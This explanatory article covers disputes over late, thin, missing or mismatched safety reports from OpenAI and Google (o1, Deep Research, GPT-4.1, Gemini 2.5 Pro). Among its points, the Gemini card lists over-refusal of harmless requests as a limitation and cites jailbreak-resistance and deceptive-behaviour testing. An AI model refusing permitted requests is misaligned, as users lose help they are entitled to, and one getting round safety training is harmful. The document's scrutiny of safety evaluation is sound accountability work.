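# Public and political pressure over late or missing AI safety documentation

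## Safety documents and the promises to publish them

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and publish some of the results. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all promised governments some form of public reporting, and a California law, SB 53, has required part of this reporting since January 2026.

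From December 2024, some of these documents came late, contained little or never appeared, and journalists, researchers, campaigners and legislators objected. The arguments were often about what counts as a safety report, what counts as releasing a model, and exactly what a company had promised.

### The documents

The model card is the oldest of these documents. Mitchell and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed it as a standard way for developers of any machine-learning model to report how well it works and for whom. *“Model Cards for Model Reporting” in 2024* (2024) lists the form's nine sections, which run from model details and intended use, through the data and test results, to ethical considerations and caveats. The card was meant to be a page or two long, according to *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021).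 One of the first examples described a program that detects smiles. Google still uses the name for its main release document, which covers a model's known limitations, safeguards and safety performance.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish system cards instead. These cover the model as released to the public, including its safeguards, and can be very long. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported a long series of tests run before release. The card is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong.

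A technical report, in Google's usage, is like an academic paper and covers the capabilities, limitations and test scores of a whole family of models. *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, records that Google planned to publish one detailed report per family, with the next due once the Gemini 2.5 series was generally available. Until then, people using a preview release (a public version that the developer does not yet call final) would have only the model card. For a later model, Gemini 3 Pro, Google also published a separate report on severe risks. On its *Frontier safety* page, Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, refers readers to such reports for full results and to model cards for summaries.

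People mix up the names "system card" and "model card", so a document's title is a poor guide to how much testing it reports. *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) uses the two terms as synonyms, and the LessWrong review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* calls a system card of more than 200 pages a "model card".

A safety framework is a company's standing policy, rather than a document about one model. It states which dangerous capabilities the company looks for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which works in a typical way, defines "critical capability levels", points at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each level and runs "early warning evaluations" to see whether a model has crossed that threshold.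 It promises to do this assessment before it first deploys a new model externally. It will reassess later versions only if they have gained enough capability to undermine the earlier case that the risk was acceptable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also tend to include plans for internal and external oversight and for periodic updates.

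A safety framework contains the rules, but the public needs a model card or a report to learn how a given model fared under them. Google's framework does little to guarantee that either will be published. Its disclosure section deals mainly with informing governments when a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and it sets no date for publishing anything.

The public learns some safety results only when a developer publishes them, as happened with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a model that works on several lines of reasoning at once, which Google released in August 2025. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) disclosed that the model had enough technical knowledge, in some chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios, to reach the early alert threshold for a capability level at which a model gives a poorly resourced actor substantial extra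 ability to cause mass casualties. Google had tested the model with multiple-choice questions, open-ended questions graded by specialists, and attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help. It had not settled whether the model had reached the full level, and it added safeguards as a precaution. Google ran the capability tests without those safeguards, so an ordinary user of the released product, which has them, could not have repeated the measurement.

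### The promises

Critics have relied on three voluntary texts. All three call for public reports, but none sets a deadline for publishing a report on a model.

The earliest of these promises dates from July 2023, when seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. In the sixth, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies promise to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should cover safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, as far as they can be disclosed responsibly), significant limitations, effects on society, and the results of adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave.

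Models are "within scope" only if they are "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so the commitments, read literally, exclude a model that only equals its best rival. The companies also said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the companies' pledges were not undone when the Trump administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI. They criticise the wording of the commitments as often vague and note that nobody set up a mechanism to monitor compliance.

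In October 2023 the G7 group of industrial democracies followed with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Nolan and Kahn reported that Google was among the companies that had committed to it. The code's first action says developers should test their systems at several points, particularly before deployment. The third says they should publish "transparency reports containing meaningful information for all new significant releases" and keep them up to date. A model does not have to outperform the rest of the industry to be covered, but the code says only that developers "should" take these steps.

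The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, matter most in the later disputes. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May 2024, during the summit it co-hosted with South Korea. (Some press reports, including Nolan (2025), *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, wrongly date the summit to February 2024.) Sixteen companies signed at first, and others joined later.

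The full text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), spreads the relevant promises over four places:

- In the preamble, signatories affirm a list of "current best practices". One is to "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations" and suitable and unsuitable uses. Safety test results are not on that list.
- In paragraph I, they undertake to assess risks throughout a model's life, "including before deploying that model or system". Where appropriate, the assessments should take account of outside testing too, for example by "independent third-party evaluators", by the companies' home governments or by other bodies those governments think suitable.
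- In paragraph VII, they promise "public transparency on the implementation of the above", which brings in the risk assessments. They may hold back whatever would increase risk, or would reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit to society.
- In paragraph VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics take part in assessing the risks of their models.

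Paragraph VIII requires less than people often assume. A company that uses no outside testers can comply by saying so. A company that does use them must explain their role, but the paragraph doesn't explicitly require it to name them. Critics can fairly reply that it is hard to explain how a government is involved while refusing to confirm that it is involved at all. AGORA's copy defines "home governments" as the governments of the countries where companies have their headquarters. Google has its headquarters in the United States, so the text gives the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models, no automatic right to see a Google model before release.

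The larger gap is in timing, because the commitments don't define "deploying". This leaves unclear whether a company has deployed a model once it opens an "experimental" version to anyone with a web browser, or only when it announces the final version. The parliamentarians who signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), the open letter accusing Google of breaking the commitments, counted public access as deployment. Google DeepMind has since come close to that view in the April 2026 version of its framework, which defines external deployments as releases to anyone outside the company, from small private trials to general release. The only deadline in the Seoul text is for the safety framework, which signatories had to publish by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

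A company can therefore publish a report months after release and still say that it kept its word under the literal wording of all three texts. The opposing argument is that people who are promised a report on a new product expect it in time to be useful. The White House text gives this argument some support because it says the reports should include tests "conducted to evaluate the model's fitness for deployment". A company that ran those tests when it was supposed to has the results by release day, which makes a long delay harder to explain, though it doesn't create a deadline.

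### Late, missing, thin and mismatched documents

Complaints about safety documentation tend to run together four lapses that call for different remedies.

A safety document is late if the test results are published after the public can use the model. Nolan and Kahn reported, for example, that the system card for OpenAI's research tool Deep Research came out weeks after the launch. Lateness alone does not show that a company skipped its tests. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), dated 25 February, states that the company carried out its safety testing before launch. But until a system card is published, outsiders have only the company's word that it did the testing.

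A safety document is missing when a company releases a model without publishing any safety report on it. Sometimes the omission is deliberate. Nolan reported that OpenAI declined to publish a report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". The promises to publish differ in which models they cover. Under the White House wording, a model counts only if it surpasses the industry's best, while at Seoul the companies defined frontier AI as systems that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. A company can usually find a reading that exempts its second-best model.

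Some published safety documents are thin, leaving out what a reader needs to judge the risk. The standard example is Google's first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was six pages long. An AI governance expert called it "meager", according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro model card published*. Length is only a rough measure of how much a card discloses about risk. By July 2025, the Future of Life Institute counted 17 pages in Google's card, but only half a page dealt with external evaluations. Companies also tend to leave out safety information more often than technical information. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) checked 100 model cards and found technical categories in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half.

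A complete document can still report weak testing. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for standardising how developers report test results, warns of "safetywashing", where developers present complete paperwork as evidence of rigorous evaluation. Readers can also miss bad news that a document does disclose. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian institute Simula, found that Anthropic had disclosed several ways the new model was less safe than older ones, but gave them little prominence beneath a reassuring headline.

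The last lapse is the hardest to spot. A document is mismatched when its results come from a different version of the model than the one people are using. The earliest of the disputes, over an OpenAI report in December 2024, was about this. Developers revise models constantly, often under the same name. Google DeepMind had to rename an earlier version "Experimental (03-25)" in a footnote to its card for *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* to distinguish it from "Preview (05-06)". OpenAI often covers new versions with supplements. Its *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), which introduced GPT-5.2, referred readers to two earlier cards for safeguards that were "largely the same", and the list on its *Deployment safety* page includes GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Supplements become a problem when readers can't tell which results belong to which version.

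### Judging whether criticism changed a document

Companies rarely admit that a complaint made them publish something, so the effect of criticism has to be inferred. Four questions help.

If a company had already promised a document, a complaint may have sped up its release but probably did not cause the company to produce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how easy it is to overestimate the effect of an article when a document appears soon after it. On 2 April 2025, Google told Nolan and Kahn that documentation was "forthcoming". They published their article on the missing report on 9 April, and the six-page card came out about a week later. Google made that statement while the reporters were asking about the report, however, so their questions may have had some effect before the article did.

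When a safety document appears within days or weeks of a complaint, the timing suggests that the complaint prompted it. After several months, other explanations become more plausible. For example, a company that releases a technical report when a model family becomes generally available may only be following its own schedule.

If a safety document supplies what critics asked for, that is often the most telling sign that their pressure had an effect, because a company publishing for its own reasons has no particular reason to match an outsider's list. If critics ask which government bodies tested a model and the company responds with a longer document that mentions unnamed "external testers", the complaint has at most made the document longer.

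A dated list of changes is the best evidence of whether a company gave a reason for revising a safety document. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and logged four corrections the next day. One updated the findings of Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of that group's report. The entry records the change and the document it now matches, but not whether anyone complained. That omission is weak evidence that nobody did, since a company may prefer not to credit its critics.

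Even four favourable answers would not prove that the criticism caused the change. Staff inside the company may have been pressing for it, a competitor may have set an example, or a law may have been about to require it, which is a real possibility for anything published around or after January 2026. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with the White House commitments. They could not tell from public information whether companies had changed their behaviour or were doing what they would have done anyway. Comparing companies helps where possible. If a rival that nobody had criticised made the same change in the same month, the criticism probably contributed little.

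## OpenAI's mismatched, late and withheld reports, December 2024 to May 2025

OpenAI drew complaints about its safety documentation for three products in less than five months. Its system card for the model o1 contained results from a different version, its card for Deep Research came out 23 days after launch, and the company declined to publish a system card for GPT-4.1.

### o1: results from another version

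OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024, together with a system card. The card rated o1 under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's main safety framework, which at the time classed a model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in each of four categories. OpenAI could release a model only if it rated the model medium or lower with safeguards in place. It rated o1 medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and low for cybersecurity and for autonomy, meaning the ability to carry out tasks without human help.

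Zvi Mowshowitz's AI newsletter post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1* (2024) reproduces the exchange that revealed the problem. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, had concluded from OpenAI's own benchmark scores that o1 was worse in many ways than o1-preview, the trial version before it. He guessed that OpenAI had made the model think for less time. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" replied that the company had not run some of the benchmarks on the release version. The Preparedness tests used an earlier checkpoint (a copy of the model saved before OpenAI finished work on it) that was worse at following instructions. Roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better".

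Roon also defended OpenAI by saying that it runs the Preparedness tests to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off what it can do. But that purpose makes the mismatch more serious, because a reassuring score for a weaker version is poor evidence that a stronger one is safe. A safety test that understates a model's abilities may lead OpenAI to release something it should have held back, while a benchmark that understates them only loses the company some publicity.

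OpenAI had cautioned in the card that its results were a "lower bound" on the risks, because better prompting or further training might draw out more ability. Mowshowitz objected that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. METR, a nonprofit evaluator that also tested o1 for the card, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed were probably spurious, such as the model misusing the tools it had been given. Testing an older checkpoint was therefore a second source of underestimation.

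He did not think o1 itself was dangerous. He would not have been surprised if it deserved a "medium" rating in more categories, but he would have been surprised if it deserved a "high", which would have blocked its release. He worried that the same combination of mistakes could one day allow the release of a model that did deserve a "high".

The American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested o1 before its release, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the findings separately in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI mentioned consulting the two institutes in its system card but left out their evaluations.

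He sent OpenAI a draft on 11 December, asking which results applied to the released model, and had no substantive reply by the afternoon of 13 December. CNBC's *AI research takes a backseat to profits as Silicon Valley prioritizes products* (2025), published in May, reported that the card included a statement that the Preparedness results came from earlier versions of o1 and that OpenAI had not run those tests on the final one. OpenAI had not replaced the results. Mowshowitz had complained in December that the card carried no such notice, so OpenAI seems to have added it later, unless he missed it.

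Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CNBC that the company had tested "near-final" versions. He thought the later changes were too minor to raise the model's intelligence much, so they didn't require new tests. He acknowledged that OpenAI could have explained the difference more clearly. His account is slightly at odds with roon's, in which the released model was noticeably better than the tested one. Both could be right if the late changes mainly improved how well o1 followed instructions. But a model that follows instructions badly will also fail at long practical tasks, which is largely what a test of autonomy measures.

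### Deep Research: a card after 23 days

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 but dated its system card 25 February. The tool searches the web for tens of minutes and then writes a long report. It ran on an early version of o3, a stronger reasoning model that OpenAI had not yet released separately. Deep Research scored 26.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions. The leading model had recently scored 8.3%, though Deep Research had some advantage because it could use the web and programming tools.

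At first, only subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use Deep Research. OpenAI wrote at launch that it would conduct "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks and months, and expected to offer the tool to the cheaper Plus tier in about a month if the safety checks went well.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, was sad that there was no system card "or even any brief discussion of red teaming", in which people attack a model to find its weaknesses. He found the launch post vague, since it could mean that OpenAI had run automated tests but no red teaming yet, or that it would withdraw the tool if later tests produced a "high" rating. Brundage accepted the case for releasing models gradually and learning from their use, but he did not think a high price excused a company from explaining what it had tested.

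Mowshowitz complained in *We're in Deep Research* (2025) that OpenAI had published a card for o3-mini, a smaller model, two days before launching Deep Research, and had apparently tested that model without using Deep Research. He called the launch "strongly against the spirit" of the White House and Seoul commitments. "Spirit" is accurate because neither text sets a deadline. The wording he quoted about new model releases comes only from the White House text.

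When Mowshowitz asked OpenAI for an explanation, it sent him a statement saying it had run safety tests, Preparedness evaluations and governance reviews on the early version of o3, and had rated it medium risk. It said it would publish its findings in a system card "when we widen access to Plus users". Mowshowitz understood this to mean that OpenAI owed the public a safety report once a model reached Plus subscribers, free users or the API, which developers use to build models into their own software, but not when it was released only to Pro subscribers. He replied that anyone could pay the $200 for Pro, so the release was not very limited where the gravest risks were concerned.

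Saahil Gupta started a Change.org petition titled *Demand for Immediate Release of OpenAI's Deep Research System Card*. Besides the card's release, it called for a risk assessment for each subscription tier, additional safeguards and continuous monitoring. It gathered 15 supporters, and the site marks it as a "Victory".

That label overstates the petition's effect. OpenAI had already promised the card, and Gupta was objecting to the plan that the company went on to follow. The card also appeared within the month that OpenAI had allowed for widening access. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept to its plan, although the critics may have prompted it to state that plan publicly, since Mowshowitz had found no explanation for the missing card at launch.

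The card partly answered Brundage's question. OpenAI listed external red teaming among the work it had done before release, and wrote that between the launch and wider access it had carried out "further human probing and automated testing for select risks". OpenAI rated Deep Research medium in all four categories, including cybersecurity and autonomy, where o1 had been low. The statement to Mowshowitz had given only the overall rating, so Pro users had the tool for three weeks without being told that it was rated higher than o1 in those two categories.

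If OpenAI had finished the main tests before launch, it could have published at least a summary of them that day. It did so for its next big model, GPT-4.5, even though it was releasing the model only as a "research preview". OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) is dated 27 February, two days after the Deep Research card. Limited or provisional access therefore did not prevent OpenAI from publishing a card on time.

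### GPT-4.1: no card

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, through the API only. By the standard it had described to Mowshowitz in February, an API release called for a safety report. This time OpenAI relied on a different exemption. Its spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 would not get its own system card because it was "not a frontier model" (*OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report*, 2025).

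Steven Adler was among the critics. Fortune reported in January 2025 that he had led safety work for product launches at OpenAI and left in late 2024 after four years. Adler called safety reports "the AI industry's main tool for transparency". He told TechCrunch that they were voluntary and that each company could decide whether and when to publish one, but he objected that OpenAI had itself told governments how much they mattered. Before the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, OpenAI had called system cards "a key part" of its approach to accountability, and before the Paris summit in February 2025, it had said they gave valuable insights into a model's risks.

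Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the policy group Secure AI Project, argued that GPT-4.1's improvement on GPT-4o made a safety report more necessary, even though it was not OpenAI's best model, because a more sophisticated model could pose more risk. OpenAI's launch material supports the claim of improvement. The company reported that paid graders in its comparisons preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 to those built by GPT-4o 80% of the time.

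Adler made a similar complaint about a change OpenAI announced the day after the GPT-4.1 launch. In revising its Preparedness Framework, the company had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are given extra training for a particular purpose. Adler told CyberScoop that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and he thought it better for OpenAI to remove a commitment than to keep it and ignore it. But he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from a promise.

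Heidecke made the best case for OpenAI's decision a month later, in a post quoted in TechCrunch's *OpenAI brings its GPT-4.1 models to ChatGPT* (2025). He wrote that GPT-4.1 introduced no new modalities (such as sound or video) or ways of interacting with a model, and that it "doesn't surpass o3 in intelligence". He called the safety considerations "substantial" but different from those for a frontier model. OpenAI had published its full *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) on 16 April, two days after GPT-4.1 came out. If the company had tested its strongest model for dangerous abilities and found the risk acceptable, a weaker one was unlikely to add much to it. Careful testing takes specialists' time, and one can reasonably argue for spending it on the most capable model. The White House and Seoul definitions of a frontier model also support OpenAI's case.

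This argument holds only if o3 was tested thoroughly, which some of the testers doubted. METR wrote that it could not make "robust capability assessments" because it had relatively little time to work on o3 and no access to the model's internal reasoning. Swan's *Safety Versus Profits* cites a Financial Times report that some o3 testers got less than a week, while GPT-4 testers had six months. Heidecke told CNBC that OpenAI needed less time because its testing had become more effective and efficient.

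The argument also leaves out safeguards. A model less capable than o3 can still be easier to prompt into misbehaving, and nobody outside OpenAI could tell from o3's system card whether GPT-4.1 was.

### The safety evaluations hub

OpenAI published some of that information on 14 May 2025, when it opened a web page of test results, its *Safety evaluations hub* (2025), which covered GPT-4.1. On the same day, it brought GPT-4.1 to paying ChatGPT subscribers and a smaller version, GPT-4.1 mini, to everyone. The table compares the scores listed in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025) with the ranges for OpenAI's models given in eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub is ‘Making AI Models More Secure’* (2025). Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 1.

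| Test | GPT-4.1 | OpenAI's models on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Declining harmful requests | 0.99 | 0.99 for most |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 | 0.90 to 1.00 |
| Resisting jailbreaks in StrongReject | 0.23 | 0.23 to 0.85 |
| Accuracy on short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.59 |
| Accuracy on facts about people (PersonQA) | 0.63 | 0.17 to 0.70 |

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training. StrongReject is an academic test that tries many known jailbreak techniques on each harmful request, and OpenAI's score measures how safely the model responds to the most effective tenth of them. GPT-4.1 had the lowest score on the hub. This doesn't show that the model was unsafe in ordinary use, since it refused plain harmful requests almost perfectly and did well against the jailbreaks that human testers had written. But its weakest result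 was in resistance to misuse, so comparing its intelligence with o3's was not enough to judge its safety. Developers had been building on GPT-4.1 for a month before OpenAI published the result.

The hub is much narrower than a system card. It covers four kinds of text-based tests: harmful content, jailbreaks, factual errors, and whether a model gives priority to the right instructions when they conflict. OpenAI's cards for o1 and Deep Research also included Preparedness ratings for weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy, and described outside red teaming and the safeguards the company had added. The hub covers none of these. For example, it shows how often GPT-4.1 resisted jailbreaks, but not how much a successful jailbreak would help someone build a weapon.

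A card describes a model at launch, while OpenAI promised to update the hub alongside "major model updates", as Wiggers reported in *OpenAI pledges to publish AI safety test results more often* (2025). This improvement could help with the o1 problem, where readers had scores for one version and were using another. But OpenAI still runs the tests and chooses which results to show, as Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* pointed out.

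It is less clear whether the criticism of GPT-4.1 led to the hub. The hub opened a month after the complaints and included GPT-4.1, which suggests some connection. OpenAI described it as part of a company-wide effort to communicate more proactively about safety. It also covered many older models that nobody had been complaining about, so it may well have been in preparation before April. The hub gave critics a few of the numbers that a report on GPT-4.1 would have contained, but not the report they had asked for.

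OpenAI advised visitors to read the hub's results alongside its system cards and Preparedness assessments, but it had refused to write a system card for GPT-4.1. The model remained in ChatGPT for nine months, until OpenAI retired it there on 13 February 2026. Developers could still use it through the API after that.

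## Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing a safety document. It argued that the release was only experimental. Three weeks later, OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Google could hardly say the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro, because it was promoting it as its most capable model yet, one that "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins".

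Within days, the weekly AI newsletter Transformer published the first detailed complaint, calling the release "one of the most irresponsible in recent memory" and accusing Google of breaking its White House and Seoul promises. Over the next 12 weeks, Google published a short model card, a much longer revision of it and a technical report.

| Date (2025) | Days after release | Event |
|---|---|---|
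| 25 March | 0 | Google releases Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an experimental model |
| Late March | – | Transformer accuses Google of breaking its promises |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that a report and model cards are "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | TechCrunch reports Google's defence that the model is experimental |
| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports that the documents are still missing |
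| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes a six-page model card |
| 16 April to 9 May | 22 to 45 | Google adds dangerous-capability results to the card |
| 6 May | 42 | Google releases an updated version of the model, Preview (05-06) |
| 9 May | 45 | Google extends the card, now 17 pages long, to cover the updated version |
| Mid-June | about 84 | Google makes the model generally available and publishes the technical report |
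| 27 June | 94 | Google updates the model card again |

### The "experimental" defence

According to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025), Google said that 2.5 Pro was an "experimental" release and that it would publish the model card when the model became generally available.

This has some merit, because Google was still changing the model. Six weeks later it released a version that was better at writing code, so a long report on the March version would soon have been out of date.

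But a dangerous ability matters as soon as people can use it, whatever the developer calls the release. Access was also fairly wide. Google was offering the model on two of its public platforms, with some limits on use, and making it widely available to American college students (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). The White House commitments cover "public releases" and make no exception for experimental ones. Google had told Nolan and Kahn that it completed two kinds of internal safety evaluation before the release, so it already had some results it could have published.

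The defence also did not explain why TechCrunch had found no card for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google had made generally available in February. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, which lists the date of each card's latest update, gives 15 April 2025 for 2.0 Flash and 10 April for the smaller 2.0 Flash-Lite. With the 2.5 Pro card of 16 April, there were three cards in a week. Google seems to have been clearing a backlog, and the press coverage is a plausible reason for the timing.

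Google had also told TechCrunch to expect the 2.5 Pro card when the model became generally available, which did not happen until June. The card came out two months before that, which is better evidence that the criticism had some effect than its appearance a week after Fortune's article. A change of label may have contributed to the early publication, because by 16 April Google was calling the model a "preview" instead of an experiment.

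In May, Google announced Deep Think in a blog post titled *Gemini 2.5* and wrote that it was "taking extra time to conduct more frontier safety evaluations". Its stated reason was that Deep Think was "defining the frontier", much the same claim it had made for 2.5 Pro in March.

Google told Kahn and Nolan that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". The wording of the promises supports Google on timing. Its denial was harder to defend on content, because Google had not yet published the adversarial-testing and dangerous-capability results that the White House text calls for, and said only that they were coming.

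### What the critics objected to

Transformer objected to the delay for reasons beyond the broken promise. It argued that without a model card, nobody outside Google could tell whether the company had run any safety tests, and that where companies regulate themselves, publication is the only way to hold them to good practice. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people build biological weapons, and Transformer asked whether Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google's benchmarks suggested was better than those models, raised the same risk. Google DeepMind had not replied to Transformer's request for comment by the time of publication.

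Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Nolan and Kahn that nobody would rush a car or a plane to market and look into its safety afterwards. Google said it had tested the model and was late only in publishing the results, so the comparison is a little unfair, but it does describe how things looked to the public, who had no results to read.

Thomas Woodside pointed out that the delay was part of a longer gap, since Google had last published dangerous-capability results in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February (Gülen, 2025, *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin*). He also wanted Google to report more often, including on models it had not yet released to the public.

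After Google published the model card in April, complaints shifted to how little it contained. Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, said that such sparse information, published weeks after the model's release, made it impossible to verify whether Google was keeping its public commitments. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the card "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency".

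Bankston was particularly concerned that the card had no detailed results from red-teaming tests, such as attempts to get the model to give instructions for a biological weapon. He suggested that Google might not have finished its safety testing before the release, and might still not have finished it. Alternatively, it might have finished but now had a policy of withholding the results until the model was available to all its users.

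He also disliked Google's plan to publish a full safety report only "once per model family". Google might then stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as one adapted to cybersecurity, even though fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour considerably. Steven Adler had made a similar objection to OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework.

Nolan and Kahn asked Google whether it had submitted the model to UK AISI or to its American counterpart. Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to test, but its statement did not address the question. They judged that by not answering, Google was "potentially in violation" of its Seoul promise to explain the role of outsiders, a complaint that a longer report on Google's own tests would not have settled.

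### From the April card to the June report

In its April *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google promised a detailed technical report after the 2.5 series became generally available and said a report on dangerous capabilities was "coming soon". Google delivered the dangerous capabilities report by expanding the card. The table compares the April card with the revised *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), dated 9 May, and with the technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025).

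| | Card of 16 April | Card of 9 May | Technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability results | None | Results in four areas, mostly for the March version | Newer results, though some are still for the March version |
| Google's Frontier Safety Framework | One line in a list of test types | Definition of each relevant capability level, and whether the model reached it | The same, with new scores |
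| Outside testers | No mention | A mention, without names or findings | Findings for most types of risk, without names |
| Government testers | No mention | No mention | "A government body", without a name |

The April card was the model's first safety documentation, but it contained little detail. About two pages covered safety, and the only figures came from automated tests of how often the model broke Google's content rules, what tone it took when refusing, and how well it followed instructions. The main safety limitations it listed were that the model refused too many harmless requests and could sound "preachy".

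Gülen reported that Wildeford and Woodside were disappointed to find no mention of the Frontier Safety Framework, but the framework appears in the list of evaluation types. Unless Google added the mention later without changing the date, the report is not quite right. The two critics were still right about what mattered, because Google gave no results from those evaluations.

The revised card met their main demand. Google had tested the model in four areas: weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity, AI research and deceptive behaviour. It concluded that the model had reached none of the critical capability levels in its framework. Google must have added these results before 9 May, because the card of that date corrects some of them.

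The most important finding was that the model had passed Google's alert threshold for a level at which it could cut the cost of serious cyberattacks to a tenth or less. Google thought further revisions might reach that level "in the next few months", and said it was speeding up its safeguards and testing more often. None of this was in the April card, which came out after people had been using the model for at least three weeks. Google either did not yet have the result or had chosen not to include it.

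The revised card also partly answered Transformer's question about biological weapons. The model produced accurate and detailed technical information, and Google thought it might lower some barriers for people with few resources, but it did not consistently get them through the hardest steps. Google added that much of what the model produced was already available from Gemini 2.0. Specialists had judged the model's answers to open questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For chemical weapons, Google had no expert assessment of its own and relied on outside testers, whose findings it did not yet report.

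Google did not give the dates of these tests, so it is still unclear whether it ran them before 25 March. In the April card, it listed the Frontier Safety Framework evaluations among activities "held prior to release", but it dropped that phrase when it reworded the sentence in the May card. In its statement to Fortune on 2 April, Google had mentioned only "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations", which are mostly about content rules and bias. It also said in the May card that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. A company with that confidence might release a model before completing the tests. This doesn't prove that Google did so, but Bankston's suspicion that the testing was unfinished remains open.

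Google also revised figures it had already published. In April it reported that the model broke content rules 4.2% less often than Gemini 1.5 Pro when responding to images. In May it put the improvement at 0.8% for the same version of the model. In the technical report, the final version broke the rules 1.8% more often than Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google had changed its tests between the April and May cards and warned readers not to compare their results. It also reviewed flagged responses by hand and found that they were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious. The figures therefore show how much the April card's reassuring result depended on the choice of test, not that the model became less safe. Few readers could have guessed this from a one-line description of the test.

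Another correction made the May card inconsistent. Google used METR's method to recalculate the model's score on a set of AI research tasks. It reported an average of 0.73, on a scale where 1 matches a good human solution. A few pages later, the card still listed the model's performance as roughly 10–30% of an expert's. Google appears to have updated one figure and overlooked the other.

### The June report and the outside testers

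Google published the technical report when it had said it would, so the criticism that spring probably had little effect on the timing. The introduction to the June version had no summary of the dangerous-capability results, but Google added one in a later version.

According to that later version, the final model or a near-final one solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges in Google's newer cybersecurity test, which Google set at the level of an experienced professional. The two earlier model versions had each solved 4. The model was still below the critical level, but the trend was consistent with Google's warning in May.

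Google also explained more about how it had set its thresholds. On the AI research tasks, the model's best solutions scored between 50% and 125% as high as the best human solutions, but did not trigger an alert. Google had set the alert threshold above human performance, reasoning that the tasks were unusually easy for AI because they were short and needed little background knowledge. That decision is open to dispute, but readers could not have learned of it from the April card.

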